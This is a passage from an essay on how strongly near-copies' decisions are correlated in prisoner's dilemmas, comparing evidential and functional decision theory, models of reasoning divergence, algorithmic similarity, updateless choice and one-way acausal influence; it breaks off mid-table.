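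Even if Alice and Bob meet all three conditions, Bob may defect if he doesn't know that they do. Alice therefore needs evidence that he knows, Bob needs evidence that she knows he knows, and so on. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Buhler thinks that players without common knowledge of their similarity will end up with unrelated beliefs and unrelated decisions, and he is unsure how anyone could establish such knowledge.

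The regress doesn't weaken the correlation between exact copies. They have the same beliefs at every level, so they choose alike even if neither has checked anything or knows that the other is a copy. Near-copies' beliefs could diverge at any level. Suppose that a divergence at any level would leave their choices unrelated, so that *C* is the probability that their beliefs agree at every level. If the chance of divergence is 10% at each level, *C* drops below 3/7 at the ninth. But higher levels probably matter less and less, because few people think about them. If the chance of divergence is 10% at the first level and halves at each level after that, *C* never drops below about 0.81, however many levels there are.

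Buhler's summary was that Alice should cooperate if she has "significant" credence both in the correlation and in the view that correlation is a reason to cooperate. Oscar Delaney objected in a comment that the conditions can't be neat if they depend on so vague a word, and Buhler answered that the exact figure depends on the payoffs. A companion note, *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, sets up the calculation for any prisoner's dilemma, using the probability that Bob cooperates given each of Alice's acts. If Bob is equally likely to match Alice whichever act she chooses, the result depends on the payoff gap between exploiting the other player and being exploited (5 here) and the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection (2 here). Alice should cooperate if the probability of a match exceeds 5/(5 + 2), the 5/7 found above.

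Delaney also doubted that the idea of "compatible" theories is useful, because the term seems to imply that any two followers of CDT are correlated, when they may both just always defect. Buhler replied that a follower of CDT is correlated with his own exact copy, even though he ignores this when he decides. When two unconnected followers of CDT both defect, their choices match only by coincidence. So on Buhler's account, a shared theory is necessary for correlation but far from sufficient.

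### Do only the resulting beliefs matter?

Another commenter questioned whether the way agents form their beliefs matters at all. Suppose that Alice and Bob use completely different methods and evidence but happen to reach the same beliefs, including the belief that they share all their beliefs and their decision procedure. If that procedure is EDT or FDT, they will both cooperate, and it seems that they should. On this view, what they ought to do depends on their beliefs, not on how they formed them. The commenter agreed that in practice two agents would rarely arrive at the same beliefs without similar methods and similar evidence.

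Buhler replied with the case of an opponent who always cooperates. Alice may cooperate because she is convinced that her decision and Bob's are correlated. But if Bob is a program that cooperates with everybody, he would have cooperated anyway, and Alice could have defected and got 5 instead of 3. Two players may believe that their decisions are correlated when they are only two exploitable cooperators who happened to meet.

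This is true, but it doesn't answer the commenter's example, in which Alice correctly believes that Bob has her beliefs and uses her procedure. The program doesn't have her beliefs or use her procedure. If we treat the beliefs as the input to the decision procedure, the commenter's Alice and Bob are exact copies at the moment of decision.

Buhler's worry is still partly right, because *C* depends on why you are unsure of your own choice. Suppose you are certain that you and Bob hold the same beliefs, and unsure only which choice your shared procedure will produce from them. Bob will then do whatever you do, and *C* is 1. Now suppose you know that the procedure will make anyone with those beliefs cooperate, but you think there is a 10% chance that you will talk yourself out of them and defect. Bob formed his beliefs in a different way, so if you abandon yours, that is no evidence that he will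 abandon his, and *C* is 0. A shared history would have made *C* higher in this case, because whatever tempted you to change your mind would probably have tempted Bob too.

The commenter had allowed for this by assuming that Alice can't change her beliefs and defect without making it more likely that Bob defects too. The commenter saw this as an assumption about the agents' decisions, while Buhler saw it as an assumption about how the agents form beliefs. Buhler concluded that he and the commenter mostly agreed and had been using incompatible terms.

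For simplicity, Buhler treats correlation as something that two agents either have or lack. Johannes Treutlein, who works on the theory behind ECL, has explained how this can be consistent with a gradual decline. If you specify two procedures and their situations completely, they are either logically identical or they aren't. The strength of the correlation varies smoothly only because you are uncertain which procedure the other agent has and what situation it is in. Treutlein adds that, on this view, humans might never be correlated with anything. So *C* can decline gradually even if no two agents are partly correlated, because you grow less confident that agents will match as they become less alike.

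### When any step can reverse the answer

The two positions make different assumptions about how reasoning works. Two simple models make the difference easier to see, though neither realistically describes how anyone thinks.

Suppose you and a near-copy each reason through *n* steps. At each step, the near-copy's thinking has probability *d* of diverging from yours in a way that reverses its answer relative to yours. The steps are independent, and *d* is the same whichever answer you are heading for. Two reversals cancel out, so you end up agreeing if the number of reversals is even.

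With two steps and *d* = 0.01, you agree if neither step produces a reversal (0.99² = 0.9801) or if both do (0.01² = 0.0001). That makes 0.9802 for agreement and 0.0198 for disagreement. *C* is the difference, 0.9604, which is 0.98². Each further step turns a fraction *d* of the agreements into disagreements and a fraction *d* of the disagreements into agreements, and so multiplies the difference between them by 1 − 2*d*. After *n* steps,

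*C* = (1 − 2*d*)*ⁿ*.

At *d* = 0.01, *C* shrinks by the same 2% at every step, to 0.82 after 10 steps, 0.36 after 50 and 0.13 after 100. It falls below 3/7 at step 42. From then on, EDT recommends defecting in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so in this game you would treat your near-copy much as you would treat a stranger, even though it is 99% like you at each step.

*C* depends roughly on the expected number of reversals, *n* times *d*. It is close to *e*^(−2*nd*), so it falls to 3/7 when the expected number of reversals is about 0.42. It takes 9 steps to fall that far if *d* = 0.05, and 424 if *d* = 0.001. An agent who checks her work and catches half of the wrong turns can reason for twice as long before the correlation falls to the same level.

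Other payoffs require much less correlation. With Lewis's thousand and million dollars, *C* need only exceed 0.001, which it does for 341 steps of reasoning at *d* = 0.01. But it would be hard to know that it did, because nobody can estimate the correlation between two people to within a thousandth. After 300 steps, whether you should decline the thousand dollars depends on whether *d* is 0.010 or 0.012.

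### When many considerations count together

Now suppose that you and your near-copy each take stock of a large number of considerations at once. Each consideration counts one point for cooperating or one point for defecting, with even odds, and you do whatever has more points. A randomly chosen fraction *d* of the considerations point the opposite way for your near-copy. When there are many considerations, the two totals behave like a pair of normally distributed quantities with a correlation of 1 − 2*d*. Such a pair have opposite signs with probability arccos(1 − 2*d*)/π, so

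*C* ≈ (2/π) · arcsin(1 − 2*d*).

At *d* = 0.01 the correlation is 0.87, and the formula doesn't depend on the number of considerations. With 100 considerations, the winning side typically leads by about 10 points, and reversing one consideration moves the total by 2. With 10,000, the typical lead is about 100 points, and reversing 100 considerations moves the total by about 20, since most of the changes cancel out. The shift is about a fifth of the lead in both cases, so you and your near-copy disagree only when the decision was close.

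| Difference (*d*) | Chain of 10 steps | Chain of 50 steps | Chain of 100 steps | Balance of many considerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.41 |

Agents who weigh considerations in this way can differ on almost 19% of them before *C* falls below 3/7. If your copy's missing neurons reversed one consideration in 100,000, *C* would be about 0.996. If the missing neurons instead caused a 1 in 100,000 chance of a reversal at each of 100,000 steps, *C* would be about 0.14.

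When two agents differ only slightly, weighing loses more correlation than a short chain of steps does. A difference of 1% lowers the correlation by 0.13 with weighing but by only 0.02 in a chain with a single step, and chains of up to six steps still do better than weighing at that level of difference. When *d* is small, the loss is proportional to its square root, so *d* must be a hundred times smaller to reduce the loss tenfold. The formula assumes that you have no idea beforehand what either agent will decide. If you were already 99% sure that each of you would cooperate, your defecting would suggest that the decision was unusually close, and your near-copy might well have decided the other way. *C* would then be about 0.79 instead of 0.87.

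Real deliberation probably mixes the two. A person thinking about whether to cooperate with a near-copy may have to settle several questions in turn, such as whether correlation is a reason to act and how similar the other player really is, and may settle each by weighing many considerations. Suppose that 1% of the considerations differ on each question, and that disagreeing on any one question reverses the final answer. Each question then multiplies *C* by 0.87. *C* is about 0.44 after six questions and 0.38 after seven, so it falls below the 3/7 threshold at the seventh. On these assumptions, *C* stays safely above the threshold when near-copies decide quickly, but may fall below it when they work through a long philosophical argument.

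### Which differences are like which model

Random disturbances, such as tiredness, mood or distraction, can fit either model. Tiredness might make you give every risk slightly too much weight, which would change only close decisions. It might also make you misread the payoffs at the start, and then everything you conclude afterwards may be the opposite of what you would have concluded when rested.

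Language models provide examples of the second kind because they write out their reasoning and choose each word partly at random. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes two samples from Claude Haiku 4.5, each playing against an agent it knew to be 80% similar. In one sample, the model reasoned that the other player had an 80% chance of reaching the same conclusion, valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4, and cooperated. In the other, it reasoned that two rational players with the same payoffs would both notice that defecting was dominant, and it defected. The model treated the other player as likely to match its choice in both samples, but it took this as a reason to cooperate only in the first, and that one step determined its decision.

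In another sample from the same study, the decision depended on how the model interpreted "similar". Told that the similarity was 60%, the model assumed that its own choice accounted for 60% of the other player's probability of cooperating, and found that cooperating had a slightly higher expected payoff. If it had taken 60% to be the chance of a match, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with 80%, it would have calculated expected payoffs of 1.2 for cooperating and 1.8 for defecting. Samples like these show that a single step in the reasoning can reverse a decision, but they don't measure how often that happens, which Buhler's argument depends on.

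Differences in how long agents think can lower the correlation more than random disturbances do, because the well-known arguments about cooperating with a copy alternate between favouring defection and favouring cooperation. The argument that defecting is dominant favours defecting, and the argument that your copy will reason as you do favours cooperating. Eells's argument that your choice adds no evidence once you know your own beliefs and desires favours defecting again, and Horwich's reply to it favours cooperating. If your near-copy always stops one argument later than you do, you will always disagree and *C* is −1. If you can't tell whether it will stop an odd or an even number of arguments away from you, *C* is 0, even if it finds every argument exactly as convincing as you do. This is only a danger while both of you are still changing your minds. Once you have both heard all the arguments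 and settled on one view, your decisions may match again, however each of you reached that view.

Rules of thumb have the opposite effect, because someone who follows a rule like "treat people like me as I would want them to treat me" reasons in one or two steps, which leaves few chances for a reversal. The decisions of two people who follow that rule may be more strongly correlated than those of two philosophers with nearly identical minds who think the problem through. The correlation then depends on whether both people use the same rule, and it can disappear all at once if one of them starts to wonder whether the rule applies.

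The effect of differences in values is harder to assess. Agents can want different things and still reason in the same way. The Center on Long-Term Risk piece gives the example of one agent who will get apples for pressing a button and another who will get money. If the first likes apples as much as the second likes money, they face the same decision. But if one has far more to gain, that agent may think harder, and then they also differ in depth of thought. Values may also influence which arguments an agent looks for and which it finds persuasive. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, which matters a great deal for a proposal to cooperate with agents whose values differ.

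## Is there a fact about how similar two decision procedures are?

Estimating how far the correlation has fallen requires a measure of how much two agents' reasoning differs, and there is no agreed way to find one. A theorist can assume a value. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* defines an equilibrium for games with a similarity parameter that runs from 0, where players choose independently, to 1, where they are exact copies. The parameter is given in the description of the game, whereas real agents have to work it out.

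How often two agents choose alike doesn't reliably measure how similar their decision procedures are. If you think through every prisoner's dilemma you meet and always end up cooperating, your choices match those of a program that cooperates with everybody, although its choices have nothing to do with your reasoning.

A critic of ECL raised this case in an online exchange with Treutlein and asked for a measure of similarity that doesn't reduce to correlation. The critic also wanted the measure to be smooth, so that the reason to cooperate should hardly weaken if two procedures differ only in some wildly improbable situation. Someone replied that agents with completely different code can cooperate if they read each other's programs and each can prove that the other will cooperate. But that is a form of reciprocity, and it doesn't help agents who can't inspect each other.

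*C* already deals with part of the problem, because it is 0 against such a program however long the record of matching choices. But the formula for *C* includes no method for deriving its two probabilities from facts about the agents. Suppose your opponent is a person who has always cooperated. She may reason exactly as you do, or she may cooperate out of habit. If you think these are equally likely, and your own choice is still open, *C* is 0.5, and with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, EDT rates cooperating and defecting equally. To estimate *C* more accurately, you need to know why she cooperates.

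### What counts as the same function

FDT is an attempt to separate real dependence from coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two pink calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink, so the colours match by coincidence. But the calculators' answers match because both compute the same function.

"The same function" must mean more than the same table of inputs and outputs, though. If you cooperate in every prisoner's dilemma, you have the same table for those games as a program that cooperates with everybody. FDT therefore has to depend on how agents arrive at their outputs, and it needs a standard for how much detail to compare. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek mentions this finer notion of an algorithm but sets it aside, and represents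 a decision algorithm as a function from situations and options to values.

The strictest standard is identical code. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the earliest cooperative solution for programs that can read each other was "cooperate if the opponent's program is equal to this program; otherwise defect". Adding one blank space to one copy makes both defect. On the loosest standard, everyone who tries to choose well runs the same procedure, and you would be correlated with nearly everybody.

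FDT's defenders want something in between. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares describe an FDT agent who reasons that her twin will choose as she does because the twin runs her algorithm or "a close approximation" of it. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022), an essay in favour of an evidential alternative, objects that they don't explain why a close approximation should be enough.

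### Is logical causation brittle?

The essay argues that on the usual version of FDT, approximating the same ideal decision theory isn't enough for two agents to cooperate. No real agent can carry out an ideal theory exactly, because the calculations are too long, so different agents take different shortcuts. In a diagram of this situation, an arrow runs from the ideal theory to each agent's approximation of it, and another from each approximation to that agent's act. An FDT agent compares its options by supposing a change in the output of its own approximation. No arrow leads from there to the other agent, so the supposed change doesn't change the other agent's act, and defecting is still dominant.

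Under EDT, you can have a reason to cooperate in the situation the same diagram describes. If each approximation differs from the ideal theory's answer 10% of the time, *C* is 0.64, as in the earlier case of two fallible reasoners, and the other agent matches you with probability 0.82. Cooperating is then worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72. An FDT agent who treats the other's chance of cooperating as fixed at 50% values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3.

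The essay concludes that logical causation, the influence an FDT agent attributes to the output of its procedure, is "brittle" because the slightest difference in implementation removes it. EDT requires only that the two agents be similar enough. An FDT agent could reply that the other agent may happen to use exactly the same approximation. For this reply to work with ordinary payoffs, the probability of such a match would have to be between about one in three and one in two. The essay puts it far lower, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory.

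This result depends on how you draw the diagram. A commenter replied that such diagrams are practical tools for predicting what happens when you decide, and that agents with different concerns may draw them differently. Two agents whose shortcuts affect only hard problems might treat themselves as running one shared procedure in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The essay considers this possibility and answers that the agents would have to divide easy problems from hard ones in exactly the same way. That seems too demanding, because if both agents solve this game by the same argument, a disagreement about some unrelated problem shouldn't matter.

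FDT can also use proofs to link the decisions of agents that aren't exact copies. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a critique of the theory, imagines playing against a twin who sits in a blue room while you sit in a red one. The twin's programming language differs from yours only in that capital and small letters have swapped meanings. Suppose you exchange "red" and "blue" throughout the complete record of steps by which you would come to cooperate. If the result is still a valid run of the procedure, it is a record of your twin cooperating. Swapping the letters doesn't change what the program does, so you can prove that you and your twin will make the same choice despite having different inputs and code.

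The proof works because the differences are only relabelling. It wouldn't work for a twin who gives slightly more weight to risk, because no relabelling turns your reasoning into hers. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* therefore considers algorithmic similarity an unsolved problem for FDT, and thinks that until someone solves it, FDT agents will reliably cooperate only with exact source-code copies of themselves.

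That commenter calls it FDT's "other" unsolved problem because FDT already has a better-known one. The output of a deterministic function is a mathematical fact, so supposing that your function gives a different output means supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests supposing instead that you are the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is possible. Kocurek similarly reads "my decision algorithm" as whichever algorithm you turn out to have, which suits the many agents who don't know their own.

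Under either proposal, if you suppose that you are the kind of agent who cooperates, you still have to decide whether to suppose the same of a near-copy.

### Which algorithm is a machine running?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is a fact even about whether two decision procedures are exactly the same. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that adds a minus sign to answers where the ordinary one shows none and omits it where the ordinary one shows one. If the sign means "negative" abroad too, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses it, so it runs a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" there, the two machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the machines themselves determines which interpretation is right. The same problem would arise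 for a predictor's simulation of you, so the advice of functional decision theory (FDT) would depend on an arbitrary choice of how to read the simulation's symbols.

A further problem arises if any suitable mapping from physical states to steps of a computation is allowed. Part of the US economy might then happen to run your algorithm, and you would have to suppose that the economy changes with your decision.

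Abram Demski, who works on theories in the same family as FDT, replied to MacAskill in the comments. He agrees that an acceptable account must not bring in the economy, but he thinks he needs facts about which computations are running for other reasons, such as to say whether an organism is suffering. He also suggests that suppositions about a procedure's output may be subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian. An FDT agent could then use them without any objective fact for them to match. His point about suffering shows why a computational view of the mind would need facts about which computations are running, but it doesn't supply them. The appeal to subjectivity is more promising, though it gives up the idea that FDT rests on an objective relation between programs.

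Another defender proposes that two programs count as the same if knowing the output of one helps you work out the output of the other. The two calculators pass this test, since seeing 7336 on one lets you expect −7336 on the other. The test only makes sense for programs whose output you haven't already worked out, but your own decision meets that condition while you are deliberating.

The 2026 critique anticipates this kind of move. If FDT counts everything about which your algorithm's output is evidence, it becomes a version of EDT and implies that you shouldn't smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Restricting it to evidence about other algorithms doesn't help. Suppose an algorithm checks whether you have the lesion and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Smoking is then evidence about another algorithm, but it still doesn't harm you. FDT's defenders therefore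 need a measure of similarity that is stricter than evidential relevance but looser than identity, and they haven't produced one.

MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendation changes abruptly where the underlying facts change only gradually. Suppose that a gene makes people likelier to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and that it also determines, by some blind process, whether the opaque box holds a million dollars. FDT treats this as a mere statistical link and recommends taking both boxes. But if the blind process is gradually made more like a person who examines the gene and predicts your choice, at some point FDT switches to recommending one box.

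Demski replies that under every theory of expected value, the recommended choice changes abruptly at some point, for example when one option's value rises past another's. But at an ordinary switch the options are nearly equal in value. Suppose the money is in the right place 60% of the time whichever choice you make. If the process counts as running your procedure, taking one box is better by $199,000, and if it doesn't, taking both is better by $1,000. A tiny physical change that altered whether the process counts would therefore move the difference by $200,000. Demski's answer works better if you are unsure how to classify the process, because your confidence can then change gradually. Taking one box is better once you think it more than 0.5% likely that the process counts.

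### Correlations without a ground truth

An EDT agent needs to know only the two conditional probabilities in *C*, not which algorithm anything runs. Martín Soto, who has written about cooperation between agents who have no contact, argues that these probabilities are less well grounded than most.

Suppose you think the other agent has a 90% chance of cooperating if you cooperate and a 30% chance if you defect, so you cooperate. Over many such cases you can check the 90% estimate but not the 30% one, because you never defect. If you are a deterministic program, it was mathematically impossible for you to defect. Soto compares this to asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of π were a 9. The digit isn't a 9, and no calculation would give the answer.

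Agents therefore learn rules of thumb from questions they can check and extend them to questions they can't. Selection favours rules that predict real results, but two sets of rules could do this equally well and still disagree about choices that nobody makes. In one of Soto's examples, Alice considers a commitment that she hopes will lead Bob to cooperate. Her rules predict that Bob would react badly, so she doesn't make it. He would have reciprocated by his own rules. They miss the chance to cooperate, and neither gets evidence of a mistake.

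Soto still thinks some estimates are better than others. He thinks selection clearly favours the belief that a near-copy will do as you do. He gives only a 20% chance that superintelligent agents whose sole aim was to coordinate would fail for this reason. His worry applies mainly to very different agents, for whom the estimates depend on long chains of untested judgement.

### How two agents could settle a disagreement

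Soto also asks what two agents should do if they disagree about their correlation with a third. Agents A and B follow EDT and must decide together whether to spend a few resources on paperclips, which they don't want. They hope that a distant AI that does want paperclips will spend a few resources on human happiness. The AI is far too complicated for them to predict directly. A thinks the AI will do this with probability 0.9 if they spend on paperclips and 0.3 if they don't, which makes *C* 0.6. B thinks the correlation is very weak, with probabilities of, say, 0.9 and 0.8, which makes *C* 0.1.

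If they help and later learn that the AI helped too, they will have predicted this equally well. They disagree only about what the AI would have done if they had refused.

A and B could average their estimates, but Soto would rather they compare the rules of thumb behind them. They can test their rules on other mathematical questions whose answers they can check, and trust the rules that do best. He describes this using logical inductors, which are formal models of a reasoner who assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. Inside an inductor, many simple strategies called traders bet on the statements, and those that win gain influence over the probabilities.

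The simplest way to pool two inductors is to take the most successful traders from each and combine their bets. But a trader may have succeeded in A's inductor only because the other traders there were weak. A more thorough method puts all the traders into one inductor from the start, averages the weights that A and B initially gave them, and gives the inductor everything that either agent has observed. This requires much more computation.

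Even then, traders that do well on other questions may misjudge the AI. Soto accepts this as the ordinary risk of generalizing from experience. Pooling gives A and B a reasonable way to agree on a number, but they can't tell from pooling whether the number is right.

A and B can't test the neglected probability by occasionally refusing at random if their choices are correlated only because they reason similarly. If you choose by tossing your own coin, your choice is no evidence about how you reason, and so no evidence about how the other agent does. You would find no correlation even with someone whose considered choices always matched yours. Soto discusses random exploration as a remedy for agents who know each other's code, and it can work if the other agent responds to what you do.

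### Could a better theory settle it?

Oesterheld expects a correct account of how agents should form beliefs about a world that contains them to also settle how strongly their decisions are correlated. On this view, if A and B had the same evidence, at least one of them would be making a mistake about the AI, even if no observation could reveal the mistake. Soto doubts that there is a single correct answer, because the answer depends on how much of mathematics you hold fixed when you suppose that an agent chose differently, and nothing singles out one way of doing that.

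Nobody has an account that would settle the matter, and Oesterheld has described how hard part of it is. In *Naturalized induction*, Oesterheld considers two possible worlds, each with an agent in a room with a button. The agents are similar and want the same things. Pressing the button gains 1 unit of value in the first world and loses 50 in the second. You know that the agent in the first world counts as you. If the agent in the second world also counts as you, you can't tell which world you are in, and at even odds pressing has an expected value of −24.5. If it doesn't, you must be in the first world, and you should press.

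This affects CDT as well as EDT, because both require locating the agent in the world. Oesterheld calls matching minds to physical objects "hard and perhaps confused". If it is confused, he seems to have much less reason to hope for a theory that settles the correlations, and Soto's position becomes more plausible.

### Which disagreements change a choice?

For an EDT agent, a disagreement about similarity matters only if the threshold *c*/*b* lies between the two estimates. If the AI's help is worth twice what A and B would spend, the threshold is 0.5, so A wants to help and B doesn't. If it is worth twenty times as much, the threshold is 0.05, and both want to help. Whether A's estimate of 0.6 is a discovery or a personal judgement doesn't affect how A should act on it, but it does affect whether A can expect B to agree after enough argument.

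The dispute about the foreign calculator is only verbal under EDT, because everyone agrees about what both machines will display. But an FDT agent's choice can depend on how such a dispute is resolved. She may agree with an EDT agent that a near-copy has an 82% chance of matching her, but if she concludes that the near-copy runs a different procedure, she may still defect where the EDT agent cooperates.

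## When does new information remove the correlation?

New information removes the correlation when you learn from it what the other agent will do. Even if you and a near-copy reason in almost exactly the same way, your choice can't be evidence about something you already know. Seeing the colour of your hat also distinguishes you from your copy, but you normally learn nothing from it about your copy's choice.

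Information about someone's choice is seldom certain, so it usually lowers *C* without reducing it to zero. Suppose a near-copy will match your choice with probability 0.9 whatever you do, which makes *C* 0.8. Before you choose, an informant who is right 99% of the time, and whose errors don't depend on your choice, tells you that your near-copy will defect. If you cooperate anyway, either your near-copy cooperates and the informant is wrong (0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009), or your near-copy defects and the informant is right (0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099). The probability that your near-copy cooperates is then 0.009/0.108, or about 8%. If you defect, the same calculation gives about 0.1%, so *C* has fallen to about 0.08.

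The table shows what happens with other informants, and what EDT recommends with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1.

| Informant's reliability | *C* afterwards | If you hear "it will defect" | If you hear "it will cooperate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | cooperate | cooperate |
| 80% | 0.67 | cooperate | cooperate |
| 90% | 0.49 | cooperate | defect |
| 95% | 0.32 | defect | defect |
| 99% | 0.08 | defect | defect |

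News that the other agent will cooperate lowers *C* as much as news that it will defect, but it makes defecting more tempting, because you gain more by defecting against a cooperator. An exact copy that has heard the same news will still do whatever you do, even if that contradicts the informant, so *C* stays at 1 unless the informant is infallible.

### The devious postal worker

In the 20-player donation game, where you give up $5 to add $2 to everyone else's payoff, EDT recommends cooperating if doing so raises the number of other cooperators you expect by more than 2.5. That takes an average *C* of only about 0.13. Oesterheld describes a variation in which you write your decision to cooperate on a postcard, and a postal worker reads it before it is sent. The worker tells you that the postal staff have become almost perfect at predicting replies to these games, and that they are highly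 confident 18 of your 19 fellow players will defect. You are then given a chance to change your answer.

If you trust the staff much more than you trust your own choice as a guide to the others, you expect one other cooperator whether you cooperate or defect, so *C* is close to 0. Cooperating gets you $2 and defecting gets you $7, so you change your answer.

The other players were at the same counter, heard much the same thing and reasoned as you did. The 19 defectors get $7 each and the one cooperator gets nothing, when all 20 could have had $38 each. Better news wouldn't have helped, because a player who hears that the other 19 are cooperating can get $43 instead of $38 by defecting. If the staff told everybody that, everybody would defect and the staff would be wrong. But a forecast of defection comes true partly because the players believe it.

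The forecast is useful to any one player who hears it but harmful when everyone hears it. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power", adapting a phrase of Paul Almond's. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* makes the same point about EDT in general. Followers of EDT can influence only what they haven't yet learned about, so information can reduce their power.

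### Watching other people play

Information can remove much of the correlation even if it isn't about the particular person you are playing. Christiano suspects that what you have already seen, such as other people playing the prisoner's dilemma, screens off much of the correlation. This means that once you know how those people played, your own choice adds much less evidence about what the other player will do.

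This works like the coin with an unknown bias. Suppose people cooperate at some fixed rate, you think every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, and you regard yourself and your partner as two more people from the same population. Before you have watched anybody, the probability that your partner cooperates is 2/3 if you do and 1/3 if you don't, so *C* is 1/3. After you have watched *n* people,

*C* = 1/(*n* + 3),

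whatever they did. Seven people bring it down to 0.1, and 97 bring it down to 0.01. By then you have a good idea of how often people cooperate, and your own choice is just one more case.

The model leaves out anything you share with your partner but not with people in general. If your partner is a near-copy of you, watching what strangers choose would remove little of the correlation between your decision and your partner's. Christiano's players are strangers to each other, so most of the correlation between their decisions may come from tendencies common to people in general.

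### Deciding before you know

Oesterheld's remedy is to commit before the postal worker speaks. If you decide to cooperate whatever you hear, you decide while you still know nothing about the others' choices, so your decision is evidence that they are deciding the same thing. A forecast of defection then can't make anyone defect. Oesterheld recommends making this a general rule, called updateless choice, instead of committing separately for each situation. Christiano also thinks the correlation is probably much larger for people who choose this way.

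You can follow the rule without avoiding information. One contributor to the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes the rule as deciding beforehand whether an act should depend on a piece of information. Usually it should. If you bite into an apple and it tastes foul, you throw it away, as you would have planned to do.

The drawback is that you sometimes act against what you now know. In the example with the near-copy and the 99% reliable informant, suppose your policy matches the near-copy's 90% of the time. Cooperating whatever you hear earns 2.7 on average, compared with 1.4 for defecting whatever you hear. But one time in ten the near-copy defects. The informant will almost certainly have warned you, and you cooperate anyway and get 0, when you could have had 1 by defecting.

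Oesterheld illustrates how information can do harm with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which the harmful information is how a coin landed. Omega, the perfect predictor from the earlier puzzles, tosses the coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), but once you have seen tails, paying gets you nothing.

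MacAskill defends the principle that if you are certain what each of your options will give you, you should choose the one that gives you most. This principle forbids paying. *Can you control the past?*, an essay sympathetic to updateless choice, grants that breaking the principle amounts to burning money for certain, but doesn't treat that as decisive. It has more difficulty with the question of which earlier state of knowledge you should go back to. You could go back to the moment before the postal worker spoke, or to your childhood, when you may have believed in a religion you have since given up. In some puzzles, you would have to go back to knowing about the game but not about the fact you are supposed to disregard, and nobody has ever been in that state.

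*Coherent Care* argues for updateless choice but acknowledges a related drawback. An updateless agent needs a prior, meaning a set of probabilities from before it made any observations, whereas EDT and CDT need only the agent's current beliefs. This could make the remedy less effective between near-copies, because two agents with different priors may commit to different policies and then fail to match for a reason unrelated to the postal worker.

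*EDT with updating double counts* also argues that followers of EDT should be updateless, whether or not they want anyone's cooperation. Suppose you think a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, and then a calculator that is right 99% of the time shows "true". You can take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence the bet loses $9.01 on average, so you should refuse. But suppose that many copies of you have their own calculators, that you care about all their winnings, and that your choice determines what every copy whose calculator shows "true" does. If you choose to bet, 99% of the copies bet and win if the statement is true, and 1% bet and lose if it is false. If you have already raised your confidence to 99%, you now count the calculator's evidence a second time, value the bet at 0.99 × $0.99 − 0.01 × $10, or about $0.88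 per copy, and accept it. If you keep to your original 50%, you value the bet at about −$4.50 per copy and refuse it.

The result depends on which copies you think you are correlated with. Commenters on the essay point out that copies who saw "false" must decide whether to bet on what their own calculator shows, just as you must. If you think you are correlated with them too, you refuse the bet whether or not you update. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* also argues against treating such results as decisive against combining EDT with updating.

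### Influence that runs one way

So far, both players have received the same information. When they don't, Alice's choice can be good evidence about Bob's even if Bob's is hardly any evidence about hers. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden works out what followers of EDT should do in that case. He writes *d*_A(B | A) for how much Alice's taking an action raises her probability that Bob takes the analogous action. This is *C* from Alice's point of view, and Finnveden calls it her acausal influence on Bob. Bob's influence on Alice, *d*_B(A | B), can be different. Conditional on evidence *e*, Alice's influence is *d*_A(B | A, *e*).

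In his first example, three people with similar minds sit in a circle. Alice can pay $1 to send $10 to Carol, Carol can do the same for Bob, and Bob can do the same for Alice. Before deciding, each learns whether the person they could send money to has paid. Alice therefore knows what Carol did, so her own choice gives her little more evidence about Carol. She knows nothing yet about Bob's choice, so hers is still evidence about his. Only Bob can send her money, so she should pay if her influence on him is above 0.1, even though she lacks influence on Carol.

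Somebody has to go first, so Finnveden gives a randomly chosen first player a report based on a coin toss. Each player therefore sees a one in three chance that her report was meaningless, which preserves some of her influence in the other direction. A larger circle would make that chance smaller. Bob will also have seen what Alice did, so if she acts differently from Carol, his position will be slightly different from hers. Finnveden thinks Alice should probably pay whether or not she heard that Carol paid, since the argument for paying is the same in both cases.

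In his second example, Alice, Bob and Carol can each choose whom to help. Each has two buttons, one for each of the others, and pressing a button costs $1 and sends that person $3. Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has 0.5 on Carol, and Carol has 0.5 on Alice. Nobody has any influence in the other direction.

| Alice sends $3 to | The analogous act for Bob | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
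| Bob, whom she can influence | sends $3 to Carol, whom he can influence | −$1 |
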